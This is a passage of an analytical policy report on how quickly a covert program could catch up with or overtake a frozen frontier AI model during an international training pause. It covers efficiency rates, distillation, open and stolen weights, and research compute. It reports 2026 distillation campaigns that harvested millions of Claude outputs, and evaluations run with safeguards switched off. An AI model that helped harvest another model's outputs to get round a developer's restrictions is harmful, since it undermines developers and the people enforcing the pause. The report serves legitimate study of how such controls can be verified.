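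Reasoning training shifts some of the compute a model needs from training to use. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so a small one can match a larger model that answers at once. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model produced about seven times as much text as the older one on the same tests, and the author's estimate of the cost of running them rises from $3.40 to $38. He still counts reasoning training as real progress. He argues that most tasks cost so little to run that catastrophic risk depends on whether a model can do them at all. The commenter replied that models are still far from that point, and that the cost of running them does matter for the work they do now. A covert program would have to run the model on its hidden chips. If it wanted the model for a few important tasks, the compute needed might be negligible, but running thousands of copies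 to do research would use chips that it also needs for training.

The author also includes distilled models, because developers will by default use whatever models exist to train new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate, but including them changes the result only from sixfold to about fivefold. Public information is often not enough to tell which models are distilled, so that comparison is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

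Although they disagreed about method, the author and the commenter made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 65 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The author predicted that a year later the least compute needed to match that score would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 times less. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly 13 times less, but added that this measure would probably overstate how much others had really caught up. Checking these forecasts requires scores from the 2025 version of the index, because its makeup changes.

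The line in MIRI's data for models scoring above 20 on the index resembles a freeze more closely than the averages do, because it starts with GPT-4, probably the first model anywhere to pass 20. GPT-4 scored 21.5 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Over the next 28 months, the compute needed to pass 20 fell 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold in total. The line includes eight record-setting models. Several of the steeper lines cover less than nine months, which is too short to support a two-year projection. GPT-4's own compute is uncertain, and the problems with tests and reasoning apply here too, but about ninefold a year is a reasonable starting point for the open conditions of those years. It is also close to Epoch AI's guess of 10.

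### Better data and larger runs

Whether a covert program could keep getting these savings depends partly on where they come from, which a yearly factor doesn't show. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient, but Epoch AI notes that the two designs aren't different enough to explain that, and attributes much of the difference to data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. They also pay for a great deal of human work. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

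Controlled comparisons support only part of this explanation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the study reported a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. Better filtering of web text can't account for a factor of a million, so synthetic data and distillation would have to supply much of the rest. Epoch AI's author isn't sure they are enough, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

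If data is the main source of these gains, a freeze on training compute would leave much of them available. A secret program could collect good datasets before the pause and keep improving them with few chips, but it would have more trouble replacing the human work. Companies that write expert problems and build training exercises depend on the leading laboratories for business, and they would probably shrink once those laboratories stopped frontier training. The program could not easily place large orders with the survivors.

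The other explanation is that some methods, like the Transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested well-known improvements, including the move to the Transformer, in a small model. Together they reduced compute 7.9-fold, well short of the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their individual savings. The paper suggests that all progress from 2012 to 2023 might amount to only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, or about 1.3-fold a year. At the size of leading runs in 2023, it extrapolates a total of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Most of that comes from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

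This makes the measured rate partly a by-product of growing budgets. The paper illustrates this with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same methods. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against the pre-Transformer design, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually level off, however good the algorithms became.

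Each time a covert program plans to train the same model with fewer operations, the run gets smaller, and methods of this kind save less on smaller runs. The straight line on the logarithmic plot should therefore flatten, but it is unclear how soon, because the experiments used no more than 10^18 FLOP. The study also leaves out post-training and takes its figures for data from other work. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

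### A 5 × 10^26 FLOP model after two years

Suppose the last legal model took as much compute to train as Grok 4, which is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 145,000 H100e running for 100 days. Suppose also that its developer used the best methods of the time. If the catch-up rate is g per year, then after t years reproducing the model takes 1/g^t as much compute, and so 1/g^t as many H100e over the same 100 days.

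| Catch-up rate per year | Chips after one year | FLOP after two years | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72,000 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 48,000 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 |
| 6 | 24,000 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 14,000 | 5 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 7,200 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 60 | 2,400 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 40 |

After two years, reproducing the model would take 44 times as many chips at a threefold annual rate as at a twentyfold one. An inspectorate that can reliably find clusters of 4,000 chips could still find the training run at the threefold rate, but at twentyfold the run would be far too small for it to find reliably. The last row is probably an extrapolation taken too far rather than a real prospect, since nothing in MIRI's data comes close to supporting two full years at sixtyfold for a frontier model.

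The rate matters less for estimating when a program of known size will catch up, because the waiting time depends on the rate's logarithm. A program with 10,000 H100e starts with a 14.5-fold shortfall. Before it could train the model in 100 days, it would wait 2.4 years at a rate of threefold a year, 1.5 years at sixfold and 0.9 years at twentyfold. A nearly sevenfold range in the rate therefore produces less than a threefold range in the wait. An analyst with a good estimate of the hidden stock can give a fairly narrow range of dates even while the rate remains in dispute. Setting a limit on the size of unmonitored clusters several years ahead is much harder.

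A hidden stock that matched even the low estimate of smuggled chips could reproduce this model from the start of the pause, however fast the compute needed to reproduce it falls. That rate matters again if the pause comes later and the frozen model is larger. With 660,000 H100e and the 31-fold shortfall projected for 2029, the program would need about three years if the required compute fell threefold a year, and just over one year if it fell twentyfold a year.

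### Why past rates may not hold in a pause

All these rates come from a period when developers published methods, ran large experiments and had stronger models to learn from each year. A pause would affect each of these conditions differently.

A covert program could still use every paper, piece of code and dataset that was public when the pause began. Some of these would take time to exploit fully, so the rate would probably be fairly high in the first year. Progress after that depends on whether the pause also restricts research. Even with no restrictions, public work would provide only part of the past gain. At the low test score that Mertens and colleagues tracked, shared progress and companies' private techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold saving, or about sevenfold each, since the two multiply. The program would have to rediscover the private techniques, steal them or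 hire people who know them. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might have trouble recruiting them without anyone noticing.

A pause that enforcers could verify would end large legal experiments. Many promising ideas fail when developers try them on large models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on how often this happens, and suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that limits on compute make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful. The loss should be smaller for a program that only aims to reproduce an existing model, because the leaders have already tested the important methods at full size and the program needs to find out which ones they kept. Some research might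 even become more useful to a program with few chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a long limit on compute could lead researchers to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Under a freeze, the supply of stronger models would stop growing, which may be the largest difference from the GPT-4 case. By 2025, a developer who wanted a cheap model at GPT-4's level could use far stronger models to write training problems, check answers and help with the programming. A covert program may still be able to use the frozen model, or other legal models, for all of these purposes, but none of them would be better than the model it is trying to reproduce. The measured rates include whatever help the later models gave, and nobody has separated it out.

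The freeze would also remove most of the competitors. The lines in MIRI's data track the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, out of dozens of attempts by many developers. At the GPT-4 level, eight of 51 models set the records. A covert program would make only a few attempts. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, after allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute about 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects models built for different purposes, but it still means that a single project can't count on matching the record.

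One simple correction is to use a high rate for the first year and a lower one afterwards. If the compute needed falls tenfold in the first year and threefold in the second, reproducing the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, or 4,800 H100e for 100 days. With a constant tenfold rate, it would take 1,400 H100e for the same period. Both rates are judgements, because no one has observed a large group of developers under a verified limit on training. An enforcer who wants to be safe should still test a plan against a constant twentyfold rate, since a program with good access to the frozen model might slow down little in the first two years.

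Post-training adds uncertainty in both directions. The compute figures behind the high estimates mostly cover pre-training. According to MIRI's analysis, post-training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of models in its data, though Grok 4 used a lot. If the last legal model depends heavily on post-training, the measured rates cover only part of the work of reproducing it. Epoch AI says there is too little public data to estimate how fast the compute needed for post-training falls.

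Finally, the chip counts in the table are for one successful run. Suppose a run takes 4,000 H100e for 100 days, the program succeeds on its third full attempt, and it uses as much compute again on smaller experiments. It then needs six times the compute of the final run, which would occupy the same chips for about 20 months. It also has to pay for data, engineers and the chips that will run the finished model. Some of these costs fall as methods improve, but salaries and the cost of human experts' work do not fall twentyfold a year.

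## Catching up by copying: distillation, open weights and stolen weights

The chip counts above are for a covert program that trains its own version of the last legal model from scratch, which would rarely be necessary. The program can use research that companies published before the pause and download a model whose weights (trained parameters) are already public. It may also be able to train on the answers of a legal model still in service, or obtain the frozen model's own weights.

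The measured catch-up rates already include some of the gain from distillation, so an analyst who applies one of those rates and then subtracts a further saving for distillation will count part of that gain twice.

### Published methods

A developer that knows how the leaders built a model can skip many of the experiments they ran to work out the method, but it still needs as much compute as the method requires for the final training run.

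Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival within seven months. The rival scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also had their own reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

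Developers that follow the leaders still need to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the leaders, spend much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments probably test new ideas, so a program trying only to reproduce a known model might need less compute for experiments. It could copy only what the leaders had published or accidentally revealed by the day of the pause.

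### Starting from an open-weight model

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that users of an open-weight model pay only for the compute to run it, not for its training, and that its developer can't withdraw it after release. The available models are large and capable. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

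How much compute a program would still need depends on the gap between the open model and the frozen one. Suppose the best open model is as capable as a frontier model from four months before the pause. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, the frozen model has about 2.3 times the effective compute of the open one. A program that could continue training where the open model's developer stopped would still have to supply 57% of E. If the open model were eight months behind, the program would have to supply 81%.

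Those percentages are crude, because a model of fixed size gains less and less from extra training. They could also be far too high if the two models differ mainly in post-training, which has usually taken far less compute than pre-training. In that case, the program might need only a small fraction of E.

The best open model may also improve during the pause. If the rules let legal developers catch up with the frozen frontier and publish their models' weights, a covert program could wait for one of those models instead of training its own.

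### Distilling a legal model

Strictly, distillation means training a student model on the probabilities that a stronger teacher model assigns to every possible next word. These probabilities carry more information than the finished text. Epoch AI points out that people often also use the word for training on the text alone.

The copying itself takes very little compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For a student with 14 billion parameters, one pass through that data takes:

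6 × N × D = 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP

Ten H100e could do this in a day. But the student was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whose original training took nearly 5,000 times as much compute (1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI). Distillation therefore takes this little compute only if a program already has a good base model, which it can get from an open-weight release.

The students did worse than R1 on every test, and the smallest did much worse. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

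| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. A covert program aimed at only one narrow skill might need very little compute. The evidence for broad ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but its developers used other techniques as well as distillation, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.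 Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts compute several-fold but less than tenfold. A fivefold cut would reduce the 145,000 H100e of a Grok 4-sized run to 29,000, which is still a large cluster to hide.

A student model also can't copy what its teacher withholds. Kimi K3 may be an example. It is not far behind the leading models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, but it is much further behind in hacking. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives its index score as 158, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, tested models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models gained full control of the target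 in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 is behind because Moonshot trained it largely on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, which block advanced requests of this kind. The evaluators had switched off such safeguards on the American models, so the results included abilities that ordinary customers can't reach. But the explanation relies on an unproven accusation against Moonshot, and the American models had made some of their largest gains in hacking only that spring, so Kimi K3 might not have caught up yet. If The Decoder is right, training on the answers of a legal model that refuses dangerous requests would be a poor way to gain ability in the fields that worry enforcers most.

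The program would then have to develop those abilities itself, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI thinks followers need large-scale reinforcement learning anyway if they want a model that reasons well in many settings. This may be part of what Anthropic means when its policy paper *2028* (2026) claims that Chinese developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. The paper gives no figure for that minimum, and it uses the claim to argue for tighter export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's competitors.

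### What laboratories reported in 2026

Developers say that rivals have distilled their models on a very large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, about 13 million of them to MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times the amount DeepSeek used to distil R1. By September, Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

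The American government has endorsed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and claims that it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). SCSP, which shares the American agencies' concern, cautions that nobody has independently verified the exchange counts, and that benchmark scores can't show how much of a company's progress came from distillation. The counts also measure benefit poorly, since a million well-chosen answers could be more useful than a hundred million ordinary ones.

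### Can a student exceed its teacher?

A developer with little compute can keep up with the leaders in several ways, but Epoch AI thinks it could overtake them only by improving its methods and data faster than they do. It thinks a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute is unlikely to manage this. The leaders can run more experiments, and they attract more of the best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Scarce compute does encourage efficient ideas, and a risky idea that fails wastes less compute when training runs are small, but most major innovations have come from companies with plenty of compute.

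Once a covert program has caught up with a frozen frontier, any further improvement, however slow, would put it ahead. Some of the techniques that followers already use could produce such an improvement.

Filtered imitation is the simplest way for a student model to outperform its teacher. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of mathematics problem in 30% of its attempts, and the program can check the answers automatically. In ten independent attempts, the teacher has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A student that trains only on the correct solutions may then solve such problems on the first attempt more often than the teacher does. The gain is mostly in reliability, though, because the student gets no solutions to learn from on problems the teacher always fails.

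Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can take a student past its teacher, because a student that practises on programs or proofs can find solutions that no teacher ever produced. The method is public, so the program would need only the compute to run it. In ordinary competition, the leaders do the same training with ten times as much compute, so the follower doesn't narrow the gap. Under a freeze, the program could pull ahead with existing methods. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't cover this case because it was about a moving frontier. How far ahead the program could get would depend on how much compute it had left after catching up.

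Combining teachers could also help. Suppose one legal model scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in programming, and another scores the reverse. A student that kept 95% of the better score in each subject would get 76% in both, beating either teacher's average of 70%. The student would be more useful as a single system, but it would not extend what AI can do, because it would still be worse than the best available model in each subject.

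There is no clear case of a distilled model overtaking the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Capabilities Index in April 2026, slightly above the 149.9 of Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, so K2.6 may have been trained partly on Opus 4.5's outputs. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely, and by then Moonshot could have been distilling Claude Opus 4.6, which was stronger than both models.

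### How far behind followers have been

In Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. When they required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months. This stricter figure is more relevant to a covert program that needs to fully match the frozen model.

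AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on long attacks against simulated networks, which the models had to carry out without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI summarises the lag of two leading Chinese open-weight models as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but DeepSeek's model was further behind on the long attacks.

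| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Long simulated attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

These estimates may understate the lag. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and the forum post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Correcting for this would turn a four-month lag into one of nearly eight months. The post adds that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. On a separate test of reasoning about photographs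 of furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months. Open models are even further behind unreleased models.

The larger difficulty is that none of these followers worked under a pause, and neither did the developers behind the measured catch-up rates. They could buy or rent at least some of their chips openly. Anthropic's policy paper cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which American law allows because it restricts the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. They also had new research to read and newer models to learn from. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

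The lags are also those of the best of many developers, and a covert program may not have their budgets. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with less than a tenth of its estimated training compute. But the GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and Kimi K2.5's estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP would still take about 1,700 H100e 100 days, not counting experiments. Six months to a year seems a reasonable guess for how long a program with that much compute, open access to research and a legal model to learn from would need to match a frontier like that of 2025. Catching up could take much longer if the frontier were later or the program more isolated.

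### Copied weights

If the covert program has the frozen weights, it has caught up. The condition C × A(t) ≥ E no longer matters, because the program doesn't have to train the model.

The program still has to run the model, but that takes far fewer chips than training it. If the frozen model were the size of Kimi K3 and each parameter took one byte, the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them could hold the weights, with a few more for working memory. With 10,000 H100e, the program could run more than 200 copies of the model, each handling many tasks at once. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. According to AISI's figures, an attempt at a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices.

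A rival government would have to steal the weights, and its chances would depend on how well the developer guarded them. The government of the country where the frozen model was trained might not need to steal them, since it could order the company to hand over a copy or could keep one the company already had. Either government could obtain even an unreleased model this way.

After that, only the cost of surpassing the frozen model restrains the program. The weights reduce this cost too, since the program can continue training them. If further training simply added to the effective compute already in the model, the condition for surpassing would become:

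E + C × A(t) ≥ k × E, or C × A(t) ≥ (k − 1) × E

If the program started from the frozen model's weights, it would need only a third of the compute of training from scratch to build a model with 1.5 times the frozen model's effective compute. It would need nine-tenths to build one with ten times as much. The saving on such a large step would probably be even smaller, because a much stronger model usually has to be bigger, and the program would then have to train most of it from scratch.

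## Estimating what it takes to surpass the last legal model

A covert program that has matched the frozen model, whether by training its own or by taking a copy, can surpass it by applying known methods with more compute than the frozen model's developer used, or by finding better methods. In the condition C × A(t) ≥ k × E, more compute raises C and better methods raise A(t). How hard either is depends on k, which sets the size of the lead.

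### The compute between one model and the next

Estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allow a rough conversion between k and test scores. A model gains about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index each time its effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so:

k = e^(lead in points / 6.5)

Claude Fable 5's five-point lead over Kimi K3 corresponds to a k of about 2.2. A 15-point lead requires a k of 10, and a 30-point lead requires 100.

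The gaps between whole generations used to be at least that large. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each new GPT generation as for the one before. Methods also improved between those releases, so the gap in effective compute was even larger. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. Much of their gain over GPT-4 must have come from better methods and data.

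With few chips, scale alone won't produce even a small lead in a useful time. Using the methods available when the pause began, the program with 10,000 H100e and a tenfold shortfall would need 22 times the compute it can supply in 100 days to gain a five-point lead. The run would take six years, or 18 years at the 30-fold shortfall that Plan A forecasts. A copy of the frozen weights would at best roughly halve these times.

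A covert program would be much better placed if the pause came while its hidden stock was still comparable to what a frontier run uses. With 660,000 H100e in October 2026, it would start about level with the last legal model. It could then train for a year instead of 100 days, which would give it 3.7 times the compute and a lead of about eight points without any new discoveries. It would still need enough good data for the longer run, and Epoch AI lists pre-training data and reinforcement-learning environments among the possible limits on larger runs.

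A smaller program can scale up its training later, once more efficient methods have freed up compute. But the efficiency gains from training on the frozen model's answers mostly end at that model's level, so only gains from other methods help the program surpass it.

### Better methods and the scale at which they work

Some improvements are much easier than others to find with few chips. Compute-independent advances help small models and keep helping as models grow, while compute-dependent advances do little for small models, or even make them worse, and help substantially only in large runs. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) sorts the main changes to language models since about 2017 into these two groups. Layer normalisation, which keeps the values passing through a network in a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016,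 and developers still use it. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory needed by part of a model, seemed to add little when researchers tried it on small models in 2019, but it became valuable as models grew and memory ran short.

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago also tested known improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original, and estimated how much more compute the unimproved model would need to reach the same error. Three compute-independent improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson estimates that the Transformer reduced it 10-fold to 50-fold in large runs. He concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

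If he is right, a program that can run only small experiments will find mostly small gains. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies often find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10. A 15-point lead would take 13 of the small improvements or four of the medium ones.

But the 99% figure depends almost entirely on one case. Josephson acknowledges that nearly all the compute-dependent advances he could find were the Transformer and some of its derivatives. His test used a single small model, left out post-training and kept the data fixed. The test can't show how many chips a program would need to find the next advance of this kind.

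Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs reach the largest scale. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can get. That is a good explanation of why the laboratories outperform universities. But a covert program with 10,000 H100e could run dozens of such experiments at once, so its capacity for experiments would be closer to a laboratory's than a university's.

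DeepSeek-V3 is Josephson's main example of progress under a chip shortage. American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best hardware, yet the model's final training run took only 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many. DeepSeek saved compute with a more compact form of attention, mixed-precision arithmetic, and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. Josephson judges that the most important of these techniques work best at scale, and he expects hardware limits to slow the discovery of similar ones.

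DeepSeek's final run would occupy only about 1,200 chips for 100 days, however, so "compute-dependent" doesn't necessarily mean that a frontier cluster is required. The comparison with Meta also overstates DeepSeek's savings, because Meta had apparently used extra compute to make up for less efficient methods. And DeepSeek-V3 led only among open models. It is good evidence that a developer with few chips can find large savings, but weaker evidence that such a developer can use them to take the lead.

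*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training methods found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute. Many of these nine are faster ways to do the same calculations, and researchers can check them without training a whole model. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100e could now perform in 28 hours.

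Inventing the Transformer therefore took very little compute, less than most discoveries in this catalogue. It is also Josephson's best example of an advance that needs scale, because learning how much it was worth and benefiting from it took a great deal of compute. A covert program with a few hundred chips might well have the right idea and not know that it was the right one.

The catalogue understates the compute needed to discover new methods. It counts only the experiments in published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, and closed laboratories' unpublished work. Requirements are also rising. Among methods that used a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the median in 2028 would be 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. With 10,000 H100e, a covert program could perform 10^24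 FLOP in three days. Even if failures raised the compute needed per success 20-fold, the program would have enough for about six successes a year.

### What the leaders spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to experiments to find out what works, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The $5 billion is based on reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure is one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which makes research compute $2 billion for 2024. The reported totals come from investor documents that included a forecast for the last quarter, so they are approximate.

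MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend most of their compute on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses stock-exchange filings to estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu AI. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

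At $2 per H100-hour, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI did not spend on final runs would rent about 260,000 H100s for the whole of 2024. A covert program with 10,000 H100e would have 4% of that, even if it ran nothing but experiments. The 500,000 H100e of the covert project in Plan A would cost $8.8 billion a year to rent at the same price, close to the $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research and development compute in 2025. Such a project would have about as much research compute as a leading laboratory in 2025, but it would be trying to surpass a model from 2029. Laboratory budgets are growing fast. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

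### The frontier rate when research stops growing

Nobody has measured the frontier rate directly. The usual estimates track the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Estimates based on pre-training error are probably the closest substitute, because they leave out post-training, where much of the gain from copying comes. By that measure, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed fell roughly threefold a year. In a more recent example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

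Even these rates may be too high for a program whose stock of chips doesn't grow. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that Davidson works with, compares two estimates of efficiency growth in image recognition. In one, efficiency doubled every nine months (a 2.5-fold increase per year). In the other, which held performance fixed, it doubled every 16 months (1.7-fold per year). Forethought suggests that part of the faster progress came from easy gains that researchers found each time hardware reached a new scale. A program with a fixed stock of chips would miss those gains because it would never reach a new scale.

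The larger problem is that the leaders achieved threefold progress while their research effort was also growing about threefold a year, in both staff and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes from this that the return to research is about 1, which means that doubling all the effort ever spent doubles efficiency. If effort has been tripling every year, everything done before the pause amounts to only 11 months of work at the final pace. A project that keeps working at that pace doubles the total in 11 months, but doubling it again takes 22 months and the next doubling takes 44. In general, the time it needs to improve efficiency by a factor of k is:

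t = (k^(1/r) − 1) / ln 3

Here r is the return to research, which is 1 for a frontier rate of 3 and about 2.1 for a frontier rate of 10. The table applies this to a project with as much training compute as the last legal model used and as much research effort as that model's developer had. The frontier rate of 10 is Epoch AI's guess for all training, and is probably too high for a project with nothing to copy.

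| Lead over the frozen model | k | Rate of 3, effort growing | Rate of 3, effort fixed | Rate of 10, effort growing | Rate of 10, effort fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.2 | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.3 years | 0.4 years |
| 15 points | 10 | 2.1 years | 8.2 years | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 30 points | 100 | 4.2 years | 90 years | 2.0 years | 7.3 years |

A small lead takes little time in every column. A large one takes far longer if research effort stops growing, and the estimate then depends heavily on the return to research. The formula somewhat overstates this time, because it assumes that researchers working in parallel never duplicate one another's work. If they do, past growth in effort contributed less than it seems, and holding effort fixed slows progress less. A program with a tenfold shortfall that can copy nothing must also make up the shortfall, so the last row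 gives its estimate for a 15-point lead.

A covert program would also have less experiment compute than the leaders had. Forethought reports that the AI 2027 team interviewed AI researchers, who thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That would lengthen the times in the fixed-effort columns by two-thirds. In Forethought's own simple equation, progress varies with the square root of compute, so a tenth of the compute would make those times about three times as long. Both estimates assume that the covert program has as many researchers as the leaders had, and that they are as good.

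### How GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run

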